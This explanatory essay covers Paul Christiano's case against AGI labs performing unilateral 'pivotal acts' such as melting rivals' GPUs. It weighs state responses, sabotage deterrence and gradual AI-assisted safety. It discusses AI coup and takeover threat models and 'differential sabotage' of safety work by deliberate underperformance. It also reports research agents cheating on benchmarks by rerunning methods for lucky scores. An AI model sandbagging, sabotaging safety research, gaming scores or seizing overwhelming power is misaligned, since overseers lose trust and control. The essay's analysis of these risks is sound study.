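# Paul Christiano's case against "pivotal acts" by AI labs

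## What a pivotal act is and why Yudkowsky thought one was needed

A "pivotal act" is a drastic step that a very capable AI makes possible and that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In the usual scenario, one laboratory builds and aligns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people across most intellectual work, while its competitors are months behind and less careful. Believers in pivotal acts say that the lab must then use its AI to end the race, but Paul Christiano thinks they are wrong.

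Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the term, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Aaronson recalls in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky has spent decades warning that an AI might outgrow human abilities and kill everyone. Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, also wrote two posts against pivotal acts.

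### The order of events

Yudkowsky wrote the idea up in 2015 on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, remembers hearing people discuss it only from 2020 on. Most of the argument that matters here then took place within about seven months, largely on the forum LessWrong and its sister sites:

- 15 November 2021: MIRI publishes the first of a series of chat transcripts, in which Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss how hard alignment is. (Richard Ngo is an AI researcher; the chat itself dates from September.) In a later instalment Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argue with each other directly.
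- April 2022: Critch publishes *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022).
- 5 June 2022: Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, gives a long numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone.
- 17 June 2022: Critch publishes *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.
- 19 June 2022: Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replies to Yudkowsky's list.

Critch was not answering Christiano. His April post predates "AGI Ruin" and disputes an argument he had heard from dozens of people in conversation. His June post quotes and disputes "AGI Ruin", but it came out two days before Christiano's. The two men object to the same idea for partly different reasons, and neither's writing should be read as a commentary on the other's.

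### Yudkowsky's argument

The case for a pivotal act takes up only a few of the early items in "AGI Ruin". In outline:

1. Several actors will soon be able to build lethal AI.
2. One careful lab does not stop the rest.
3. No act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop them.
4. So the first actor with an aligned AI must use it for something drastic, while few others have one.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise by pointing out that the hardware is everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He says that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He does not derive these figures, and in the chat with Ngo he was looser, saying that in the best case only a very few actors would have AGI for three months to two years. The exact length matters less to him than the trend, which is that as the technology improves,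 increasingly weak actors with a smaller share of the world's computing power gain the same ability. If all the big players hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

Yudkowsky uses the second premise to answer anyone who proposes building only modest, harmless systems. He argues that one lab's restraint does not protect anyone from its competitors. A sponge is harmless too, he remarks, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. He picks Facebook because its AI leadership openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

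Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the claim that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning ways for an AI too weak to be dangerous to stop all the other projects. He asks why, if such an AI could do this, people can't do it today without the AI. If the answer is that other actors of roughly equal ability would resist, then the AI has to come up with strategies that its makers could not have found themselves, and an AI that can do that is no longer weak enough to be safe.

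Ngo suggested two candidates to Yudkowsky. The first was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than building nanotechnology, since the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. The second was an AI that only proves mathematical theorems. Yudkowsky was more open to this one, and said that if proving theorems could save the world, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. But he added that he wouldn't know how to build even that AI without killing everybody. In "AGI Ruin" he writes that nobody in his community has managed to name a pivotal weak act because none exists.

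So this premise rests on a search that has found nothing and a reason to expect that further searching will also fail. The reason is decent but has a gap. Without superhuman cunning, an AI might still do a great deal of work that people could do in principle but can't in practice, because it would take them too long or cost too much. Christiano's gradual alternative depends largely on whether enough of this work would add up to safety. The final step also has a gap, since it assumes that the lab must do the stopping itself, with no help from a government or anyone else.

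If the argument holds, it sets a very demanding standard for alignment research. An AI that can perform the act can also kill everyone, and only its design keeps it from doing so. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core that needs constant upkeep to stay below meltdown. A lab can't practise by making a thousand failed attempts to shut down the world's AI hardware, because people will notice. The good behaviour the AI learned in safe training has to carry over, the first time, to a task nobody has tried. Yudkowsky therefore asks little of the result. He would accept an AGI that performs the task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

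### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's standard example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which companies train and run AI. In his chat with Ngo, he gives a more specific version, in which the AI designs self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air, melt every GPU on Earth and do nothing else.

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs to illustrate roughly how much power a pivotal act would need, but people often take it for his plan. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, for example, presents the pivotal act as his solution to unaligned AI, with GPU-melting as the sample. In "AGI Ruin", he calls burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power the real act would need. He says it is not what you would actually want to do with a powerful AGI, because machines that hunt for chips through the whole messy world would be needlessly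 hard to align. He chose it partly so that he could tell an outraged listener he was not really advocating it, since every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window (the range of policies that respectable people are willing to discuss). If it were not an overestimate, he adds, it would be the smallest act that works, and he could not issue that denial.

Yudkowsky was not speaking only hypothetically, since he disowns melting GPUs but not acts of that size. In the 2021 chat he said he had a different act in mind, which he did not name, that was easier to align and just as far outside the Overton window. Critch was not sure whether "AGI Ruin" was telling AGI developers to burn other people's hardware, but thought one could certainly read it that way. Yudkowsky answered in the comments to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that he used the phrase "to be frank about these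 things being scary", and that milder-sounding proposals mostly sound milder because they are vague. Another commenter under Critch's post called GPU-melting a "toy proposal" and offered a gentler one. In it, the AGI would build fast computer emulations of human brains and run thousands of copies of the best thinkers, who would watch the world's AI projects and step in locally where something dangerous was about to happen.

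### Two senses of the term

Many people take "pivotal act" to mean a single drastic action, made possible by AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. This report has used the term in that narrow sense so far. In a broader sense, it means anything that ends the period of acute risk, however undramatic.

The Arbital article, which LessWrong now hosts, fits neither sense exactly. It defines pivotal acts as actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later, and adds that by late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard". The main requirement is that the effect be large. Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded", meaning that he expects people to stretch it and wants them not to. He excludes anything that is only one of many contributions to some general good, such as progress in mathematics or friendlier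 relations between countries.

Yudkowsky explains the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones bad, and someone deals until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A pivotal act need not involve force. One of his examples is an AI that uploads fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. He counts this as pivotal because it would change the situation so much, even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment.

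Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who also took part in the MIRI conversations, drew the line between the narrow and the broad sense in an online comment. Shah's own plan is to find a method of aligning AI that costs little compared with the cost of making the AI capable, get everyone to use it, and add some regulation to catch the stragglers. Shah expects that Yudkowsky would call this a pivotal act, by way of "magical" cheap alignment that nobody will have in time. People who borrow their views from Yudkowsky react differently, in Shah's experience. They see no gameboard-flipping moment in the plan, and they conclude that it ends with everyone dead. Shah regards pivotal acts in the broad sense as strategically important and has little interest in the narrow kind. (What Yudkowsky would say is Shah's guess, though the Arbital article makes it a plausible one.)

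Three cases show how much hangs on the choice.

Destroying rivals' chips is the model example of a pivotal act in the narrow sense. To qualify in the broad sense too, it has to end the acute risk. Melting the chips once is not enough, because factories can make more, so the destruction has to continue or something else has to follow it. Raemon complains about stretching the term to cover things that delay AGI by a few years or decades. A reply to Raemon's post allows that a delay can count if somebody has a second plan that will end the risk in the time gained. Destroying the chips also requires what writers on AI risk call a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in power so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. Christiano glosses the phrase as "overwhelming hard power", and he bases his objection about how existing states would see such a lab on that power.

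A treaty against building dangerous AI is not a pivotal act in the narrow sense, because many governments bring it about by consent and need no AI to do it. It could be one in the broad sense if it holds everywhere for as long as necessary, which by Yudkowsky's first premise means stopping progress in both chips and algorithms. An early version of the Arbital article listed a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Yudkowsky later proposed something like a treaty in public. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, from 2023, asks states to shut down all the large computing clusters, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, lower the cap over time, and track every GPU sold, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wants states to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war. Under this proposal,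 states would enforce the limits, rather than a lab with a superhuman machine.

A widely adopted safety method, as in Shah's plan, would fully count as pivotal in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, because no lab would attack anyone and there might be no single day on which the danger ended.

Christiano is therefore objecting to pivotal acts in the narrow sense. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that no particular act needs to be pivotal for aligned AI to greatly reduce the risk. Under the broad definition, his own alternative would count as pivotal if it worked, and his remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky, still a large one, would be about whether it can work.

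### What Christiano grants

Christiano lists 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky before his 27 disagreements, and several sound like premises of an argument for a pivotal act. He thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe looks like an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. Giving AI control of weapons might speed this up, but he estimates by less than a year. If incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere, he sees very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control of its future. This is close to Yudkowsky's point that one lab's caution does not protect the world from other labs.

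He is not optimistic about politics either. He thinks that even if everyone agreed the risk was real, the world's response could easily achieve nothing. He calls "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem because it needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and after COVID he was less confident.

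## Why a lab with overwhelming power would threaten states

Low as his opinion of governments is, Christiano would still rather work through them than have an AI lab do the job by force. He gives his reasons in the sixth of his disagreements, a single dense paragraph in a list that he describes as "mostly stated without argument". It makes roughly these claims:

1. Many proposed pivotal acts require a decisive strategic advantage, which the lab would then use for something fairly limited, such as restricting who can have powerful computers.
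2. The same power would let the lab impose any world order it liked.
3. Existing states would see the lab as a threat to their existence, and they would be correct.
4. A covert takeover would be harder than Yudkowsky thinks, and governments would respond more strongly and effectively.
5. Ordinary policy influence is much likelier to succeed than humanity is to survive on Yudkowsky's estimate.

Christiano also calls this kind of plan "toxic" and doesn't elaborate.

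### Why limited aims don't reassure anyone

Suppose a lab wants only to destroy the world's AI chips. Some of those chips belong to armies, and some are in countries with nuclear weapons, so the lab would need enough power to overrule any government. Once it had that power, only its own restraint would keep it from doing more.

The lab's power would probably be general even if it built a tool with only one use, such as Yudkowsky's imaginary nanomachines that melt GPUs and do nothing else. An AI that can design those machines can presumably design others. Yudkowsky would have trouble denying this, because he holds that any AI able to perform a pivotal act is also able to kill everyone.

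A better objection is that the lab might be unable to overcome nuclear weapons. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence (an AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field) could neutralise a nuclear arsenal. Governments can keep their launch systems off any network, and an attack that disabled most of the missiles might still leave dozens of warheads. If so, the lab's power would not be overwhelming, and nuclear states would have less to fear. But then the lab couldn't force those states to give up their chips unless it could do so without being identified. If the lab is strong enough to carry out the plan openly, states have good reason to fear it.

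Christiano says that states would perceive the threat "correctly", which implies that even a sincere lab could not remove their fear by explaining itself. Delaney considers a similar problem between countries, and finds it hard to imagine any promise the United States could make before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards, when foreign pressure no longer worked. One possible remedy is to train the AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Delaney suspects that the US would not want to constrain itself so tightly. A company would have the same trouble making its promises believable, and its owners and staff can change.

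Delaney points out that a country able to defeat its rivals may not be able to do so cheaply. A country with a decisive advantage might leave its rivals alone because crushing them would cost too much in lost trade or diverted resources. This makes the worst outcome less likely. Still, a state that survives only because nobody finds it worth destroying has lost control of its own security, and I can't see a government accepting that.

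### "Existential threat" and "act of war"

In this argument, Christiano uses the phrase "existential threat to existing states". Readers sometimes paraphrase the argument as calling a pivotal act an act of war, but he doesn't use the word "war" in the post or in his comments beneath it on the Alignment Forum.

Christiano discusses war in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, but he doesn't compare a lab's unilateral action to war. He expects AI systems to fight wars on people's behalf, and he describes an AI coup that people can't stop because they are in the middle of a war and would have to switch off their own robot army.

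The closest he comes is an answer about Anthropic. Patel asked because Christiano then belonged to the trust that would eventually choose most of the company's board. Christiano said he would be unhappy if Anthropic decided that it had seen enough and was ready to hand the future to its AI. He didn't want to make that decision himself, either. He thought a company should build the technology in a way that doesn't commit humanity to one course. He was talking about giving power to AIs rather than taking it from states, but his complaint about one company deciding for everyone applies to both. That complaint may be part of what he meant by "toxic". Critch has a related worry in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He expects a single lab's plan to create more dangerous dynamics between labs and militaries than a shared effort would.

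People compare melting another country's chips to war because it means destroying property on that country's territory, by force and without its consent. If a foreign army did this, everyone would call it an act of war.

Unlike a foreign army, a lab has no territory and operates under a government that can arrest its staff or cut off its electricity. Other countries would probably complain to that government first. The lab would also threaten its home government, which makes the situation partly like a coup.

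On Christiano's account, the threat also comes before any act of war. The lab becomes a threat as soon as it has overwhelming power, even if it has not yet interfered with any chips.

### Could the lab keep it secret?

If governments would try to stop the lab, the lab has to become unstoppable before they notice. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), gives some reasons to think this would be difficult. According to the paper, one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could attack it during construction.

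The lab's own government has easier options. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing laws let governments take control of AGI as a military and security technology, if they take its potential seriously. Informal monitoring would be easier still, and officials could increase it as AGI came closer. The article leaves open whether they would act in time.

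Speed is the lab's main advantage. Christiano himself sees a real chance that AI will go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable within months. He also doubts there will be a strong consensus about the danger beforehand. Officials who don't understand what a lab has built can't respond very effectively. A smarter AI might also make up for the lab's lack of soldiers and money. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* poses the question of whether a company whose AI has an IQ of 150 would make faster progress than a competitor whose AI has an IQ of 130 but ten times the computing power. A small advantage in intelligence decides some contests, but nobody knows whether taking over the world is one of them.

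Christiano complains of strong social and political pressure to discuss how AI shifts power between people, at the expense of the risk that AI itself takes over. This pressure makes alignment harder to explain to government officials. But it also supports his argument, because it suggests that governments might notice a company becoming too powerful well before they understood why its AI was dangerous.

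### Comparing policy with force

Christiano admits that it would be "an unusual success in historical terms" if governments restricted powerful computers. He claims only that this is much likelier than survival is on Yudkowsky's estimate, which is very low. Yudkowsky writes that current techniques aren't on course to deliver even near-certainty that an AGI won't "disassemble literally everyone".

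To use invented numbers, suppose a lab has a 10% chance of aligning a sufficiently powerful AI, then a 50% chance of getting past the world's governments, and then a 50% chance that the act works. The plan would succeed 2.5% of the time. A policy campaign with a 5% chance of success would normally look terrible, but it would be twice as likely to succeed as the lab's plan.

This is why Christiano says preferring the lab's route requires "extreme confidence about details of the policy situation". On these numbers, you would have to be more than 97.5% sure that policy will fail. He grants that someone who knew a lot more about government than he does might be justified in being that confident, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky is.

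Christiano's comparison, as he states it, is too generous to policy because the two kinds of success leave the world in different positions. A successful pivotal act leaves somebody with an aligned AGI, whereas after a successful restriction on computers, researchers still have to solve alignment while the restriction lasts. If they manage it half the time, the 5% chance of good policy becomes a 2.5% chance of a good outcome, and policy's advantage disappears. He would do better to compare the chances of ending up safe by each route.

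Another advantage of policy is that if a campaign for regulation fails, people can try something else for as long as nobody has built a lethal AI. A lab that fails while building an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act may kill everyone.

Christiano agrees with much of the objection that governments are too slow or incompetent, and commenters under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* debated it using COVID as an example. One pointed out that early responses varied a lot, from very poor in the United States to quite good in Taiwan. The good ones were perhaps one or two standard deviations better than the median, so the commenter thought failure wasn't inevitable. Another replied that COVID was a much easier problem than AI, because governments had dealt with similar diseases before, masks were cheap, and a virus can't deliberately outwit the people fighting it.

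The first commenter replied that COVID killed people without threatening states, and that some states even gained power during it. AI might threaten the states themselves, and governments may try harder when their own survival is at stake. This fits well with Christiano's prediction about how governments would treat a powerful lab.

Critics could accuse Christiano of inconsistency, because if governments can't agree to restrict computers, there is little reason to expect them to stop a lab from taking over. This objection weakens his case in two ways, since incompetent governments would make policy less likely to work and a coup more likely to succeed.

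I think he can mostly answer it, because a single government can stop a company within its own borders, whereas restricting the world's computers needs nearly every government to cooperate. Government incompetence also doesn't make it any easier to align the lab's AI, which Yudkowsky considers the hardest part of the plan.

A lack of time may be a more serious difficulty. Another commenter told Christiano that anyone who expected transformative AI sooner than he did should also expect less from politics. In 2022 Christiano gave about a 15% chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and 40% by 2040. A slow route like legislation is less useful when there is less time, but haste also makes it harder to align a powerful AI.

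### If a state makes the attempt

Much of this changes if a government seeks dominance itself or takes over a lab that could attempt it. A government has an army and can negotiate with other countries. The lab would no longer threaten its own state, but every other state would still have the same reason to worry.

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would act before the outcome was clear. Suppose the US races towards superintelligence. If the US loses control of its AI, China is in danger along with everyone else, and if the US keeps control, it can dictate terms to China. Both outcomes threaten China's survival, so it has a reason to wreck the project before it is finished.

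China could start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the AI's training data or hackers spoil the training process. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If that failed, China could openly attack the datacentres' cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at the datacentres themselves. As a last resort it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The US could do all this to a Chinese project too. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Countries that expect sabotage have little reason to seek overwhelming power through AI.

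The paper applies this to a proposal from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Satellites would easily spot the site, and China would not wait for the project to succeed. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The comparison with war is literal here, because states could end up fighting one.

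Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepts much of this reasoning but doubts that events would follow it. Delaney divides the argument into three steps and gives each a rough probability:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
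| If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. Only the first two steps matter for Christiano's argument, which depends on states seeing the threat and responding effectively. The combined probability of those two steps is 42%. These figures are one person's guesses about two countries, and a lab acting alone would probably be less likely to succeed, since its own government would also oppose it.

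China might hold back from attacking because an attack on American soil could bring fierce retaliation, or because it expects to catch up by stealing the latest AI. There is also no obvious moment to strike. A nuclear launch is a definite event, but a country can add computing power gradually without ever crossing a clear line. Delaney replies that vague threats can work. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and the uncertainty still deters it.

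The US might also ignore the threat. China has issued many "final warnings" that had little effect, and American companies could spread their training across many sites or move it underground. Delaney also asks whether such a standoff is desirable. Sabotage might force both countries into a slow and careful joint approach, or it might start a nuclear war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* supports Christiano's view of how states would react to a bid for dominance, but it also gives reason to doubt his faith in policy. The paper dismisses voluntary moratoriums because militaries want exactly the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and it calls a treaty without verification "toothless". It expects the threat of sabotage to give countries the leverage to demand inspections. If that is right, the "more traditional policy influence" that Christiano prefers might not restrain anyone without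 some force behind it. That force would at least be shared among states that could check one another, which is much better than a single lab holding it unchecked.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government came into open conflict with Anthropic, a leading AI lab, over something much smaller than a bid for world power. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

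Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation. This was a contract dispute over how the government could use Anthropic's product, and Anthropic fought it in court like any other company, so it bears only indirectly on Christiano's argument. It also isn't evidence of whether officials would detect or stop a secret takeover. But the government used strong legal measures against a lab over a far milder disagreement, and it would presumably do much more to a company that could disarm it.

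## Whether aligned AI can lower the risk without one decisive act

Christiano also thinks that no lab needs to perform a pivotal act at all. In the fifth disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he names three ways for aligned AI to shorten the dangerous period:

- It can speed up alignment research.
- It can demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous.
- It can use up "free energy", Christiano's metaphor for unused opportunities, such as insecure computers or untapped profits, that an unaligned AI could exploit to grow explosively.

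Many labs, companies and governments could use aligned AI to lower the risk at the same time, and no single contribution would have to be decisive. Christiano thinks looking for one pivotal act gives people unrealistic ideas about what AI labs should do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), credits Christiano with this point and calls the gradual route a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps people build more capable AI, which helps them build the next one. In the other, AI that people can already use safely helps them make the next generation safe, measure how dangerous it is, and slow down when they need to. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or hold it back.

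### How small reductions add up

Some invented numbers show how this could work. The table gives the total risk of an AI catastrophe for three different yearly risks.

| Yearly risk (invented) | Total over ten years | Total over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 65% | over 99.9% in a century |
| 10% at first, then 30% lower each year | 28% | 29% for all time |
| 1% every year | 10% | 63% in a century |

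In the middle row, the yearly risk falls from 10% to 7%, then 4.9%, and so on. No single year's progress decides the outcome. If people made no progress in the first year, the risk would stay at 10% for a second year, and the all-time total would rise from 29% to 36%. A stall in the fifth year would raise the total only to 31%.

As the bottom row shows, even a constant risk of 1% a year is more likely than not to end in catastrophe within a century, so the risk has to keep falling. It also has to fall fast enough. If the yearly risk is 10% divided by the number of the year (10%, then 5%, then 3.3%, and so on), it never stops falling, but a catastrophe is still certain eventually because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit.

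Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that the risk falls. He expects a growing number of actors to be able to build lethal AI, which would raise the yearly risk, so Christiano's three channels would have to reduce it by more to compensate. The middle row is also a grim result by any normal standard. About a third of its total comes from the first year, before anything has improved, so gradual work helps most if it starts while AI is still fairly harmless.

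### Whether AI is useful before it is dangerous

Yudkowsky says that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to save the world. One answer, from Christiano's seventh disagreement, is that such an AI can still help with research. In 2022 he expected AI systems to generate ideas, spot problems with them and suggest changes, at first in a small way, well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research.

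He accepts that this doesn't eliminate the problem, since there is no guarantee that AI can solve alignment if humans can't. He claims only that AI self-improvement need not outpace alignment research, because AI would speed up both.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post for LessWrong, doubts that AI would speed up AI research and alignment research equally. She thinks it may be much easier to specify a precise goal for AI research, and a precise goal makes it easy to produce training data. AI would then become good at improving AI before it became good at alignment research.

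Kosoy also has a mathematical version of this worry. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is the level of technology. Its solution is a hyperbola, x = 1/(T − t), which rises smoothly but becomes infinite at time T. Kosoy suggests that AI built specifically for self-improvement might follow a second hyperbola, which starts below the first and later overtakes it. Growth would suddenly become much faster where the curves cross, though ability itself wouldn't jump. The explosion would come much sooner than on the first curve, so a lab that had planned its safety work around that curve would run out of time.

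Christiano's argument depends on a period that Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't take power from humanity, given people's precautions. Carlsmith isn't sure that such a period exists, and even if it does, AI might pass through it very quickly, or people might fail to get the useful work out of their AI. He suggests that if labs can slow down only for a limited time, they might do best to slow down during this period, when AI can make the most of the delay. But he warns that a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last second deserves scepticism.

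According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leadership thought in early 2024 that people shouldn't attempt alignment until they had enhanced human intelligence. This would probably require a long global pause in AI development. Carlsmith thinks such a pause would be so hard to achieve that he wants very strong reasons before anyone gives up on help from AI.

### AI systems that do alignment research

For this channel to work, AI has to find good methods, people have to be able to recognise them, and labs have to adopt them before capabilities move too far ahead.

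There is now good evidence that AI can find alignment methods when success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, using about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each attempt.

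The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on one test, even if it improved on the others. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, though this check could miss losses of around ten percentage points.

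The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults, did worse. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

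A smaller test bears more directly on Christiano's hope, which depends on each generation of AI helping to align the next. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released model, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

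All of this depends on having a test to improve against. There is no benchmark for a fault nobody has noticed, and some faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues say alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason, much as Kosoy feared. Their agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Monitors caught these attempts, but the agents weren't trying very hard to hide the cheating.

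Much alignment research has no benchmark, so people have to judge its quality themselves. Christiano expects this to be manageable, and wrote in 2022 that in research "verification is much, much easier than generation". Carlsmith is less sure. One of his main worries is that people won't be able to get good safety work out of an AI because they won't be able to tell whether the work is good. The benchmark experiments don't settle this. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, where the people checking an AI's work can miss its mistakes.

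Carlsmith also worries about "differential sabotage", in which a power-seeking AI does worse work on safety than on capabilities because it doesn't want the safety work to succeed. The sabotage is easier to hide if people can't judge the work well.

Christiano thinks training would weed out AI systems that hide their abilities, because developers constantly reward impressive results. Kosoy replies that this depends on how developers build the AI. If they train it in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with little, it could be capable of the new work but fail on purpose. Alignment research may well be a field with little data, if Kosoy is right that its goals are hard to specify.

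### Showing people the danger

A demonstration lowers the risk only if it convinces people who can restrict AI and they act in time. This will be hard if Christiano is right that even people who worry about AI accidents tend to drift towards risks that sound realistic and less like science fiction. He says this tendency may not change until after AI poses an existential risk.

Christiano hopes experiments can convince people when arguments don't. Researchers can already make small examples of alignment failures, and he thinks they can study AI that deceives its developers before such deception becomes dangerous. Carlsmith would have AI help build these examples and explain the danger to the public. Critch also wants labs to show outsiders what their AI can do.

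Officials might still dismiss such an example. Christiano admits that it isn't clear which analogies are right, so a sceptic can say that a small model's deception in a laboratory reveals little about a far more capable AI. It is easier to show that an AI is powerful, but that doesn't show that it might turn against its developers.

Carlsmith would also use AI to forecast the risks. People can check forecasts against events, which makes it easier to train an AI to produce them and to judge how much to trust it. Officials who believed the forecasts would still have to agree on limits with their rivals. Carlsmith hopes AI could help them do so by finding deals that benefit both sides and making promises easier to verify.

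### Using up the free energy

If aligned AI systems have already fixed the insecure computers and taken the easy profits, an unaligned AI has to compete for everything it gets, so it can't grow explosively and people have more time to notice it. This works only if the aligned systems are about as capable as the unaligned one, they get to the opportunities first, and their owners let them act.

Carlsmith is more enthusiastic about defence than about commercial competition, which he doubts is the best use of safety efforts. He proposes using AI to secure the world's software, watch for rogue AI activity, detect manipulation, and prepare for biological attacks with cheap tests and better vaccines. He notes that better security could also weaken the threat of cyberattacks, and this threat is part of the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

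A commenter under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* named three kinds of opportunity that aligned AI would leave unused:

- Some require more trust than people have in their AI. A government might refuse to let even an apparently aligned AI run its nuclear forces, but an unaligned AI wouldn't wait for permission.
- Some require someone to break laws or norms, for example by entering other people's computers to repair them.
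- Some serve ends that nobody wants, such as making the air unbreathable.

The first two leave a gap that people could narrow by testing AI until they trust it more or by changing the law. The last is a harder problem for Christiano. Aligned AI can remove the opportunity for a profitable trade by making the trade first, but it can only defend against a way of killing everyone, so his argument then depends on whether defence can work.

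### Whether defence can work

In replies to Shah's comment setting out the plan for cheap, widely used alignment, people debated what would happen if almost everyone had aligned AI and one secret military lab accidentally built an unaligned one. One of them argued that attackers have a permanent advantage because nobody, however intelligent, can build a shield that withstands the strongest weapons.

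Another replied that nuclear powers coexist without any such shield because each could still retaliate after an attack, and that an aligned AI could make so many copies of itself that no attacker could be sure of destroying it. The counterargument was that deterrence works on governments because they care about their citizens and fear being weakened, whereas an unaligned AI might care about nothing on Earth and could send backup copies of itself into space.

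Another participant in the discussion cited *Scaling Laws for Board Games*, a study of AI systems that play the game Hex. Within a certain range, a system needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two thirds of the time. This matches a simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. In this model, a player with c times its opponent's computing power wins with probability c/(c + 1).

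If real conflict worked like this, aligned systems with 100 times the computing power of an unaligned one would lose about 1% of the time. One such contest a year would give the 1% yearly risk in the bottom row of the table above. Real conflict could also be much less balanced than Hex, where both players have the same aim and know all the rules.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* sets out when defence would fail and someone would have to strike first. This requires at least one kind of attack that favours the attacker over the defender, or the cleverer side over the better equipped one, and that is also cheap or easy to hide. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they need scarce uranium and a complicated development process, so the world has kept them to about nine countries. A weapon that anyone could make for a few hundred dollars would be far harder to ban.

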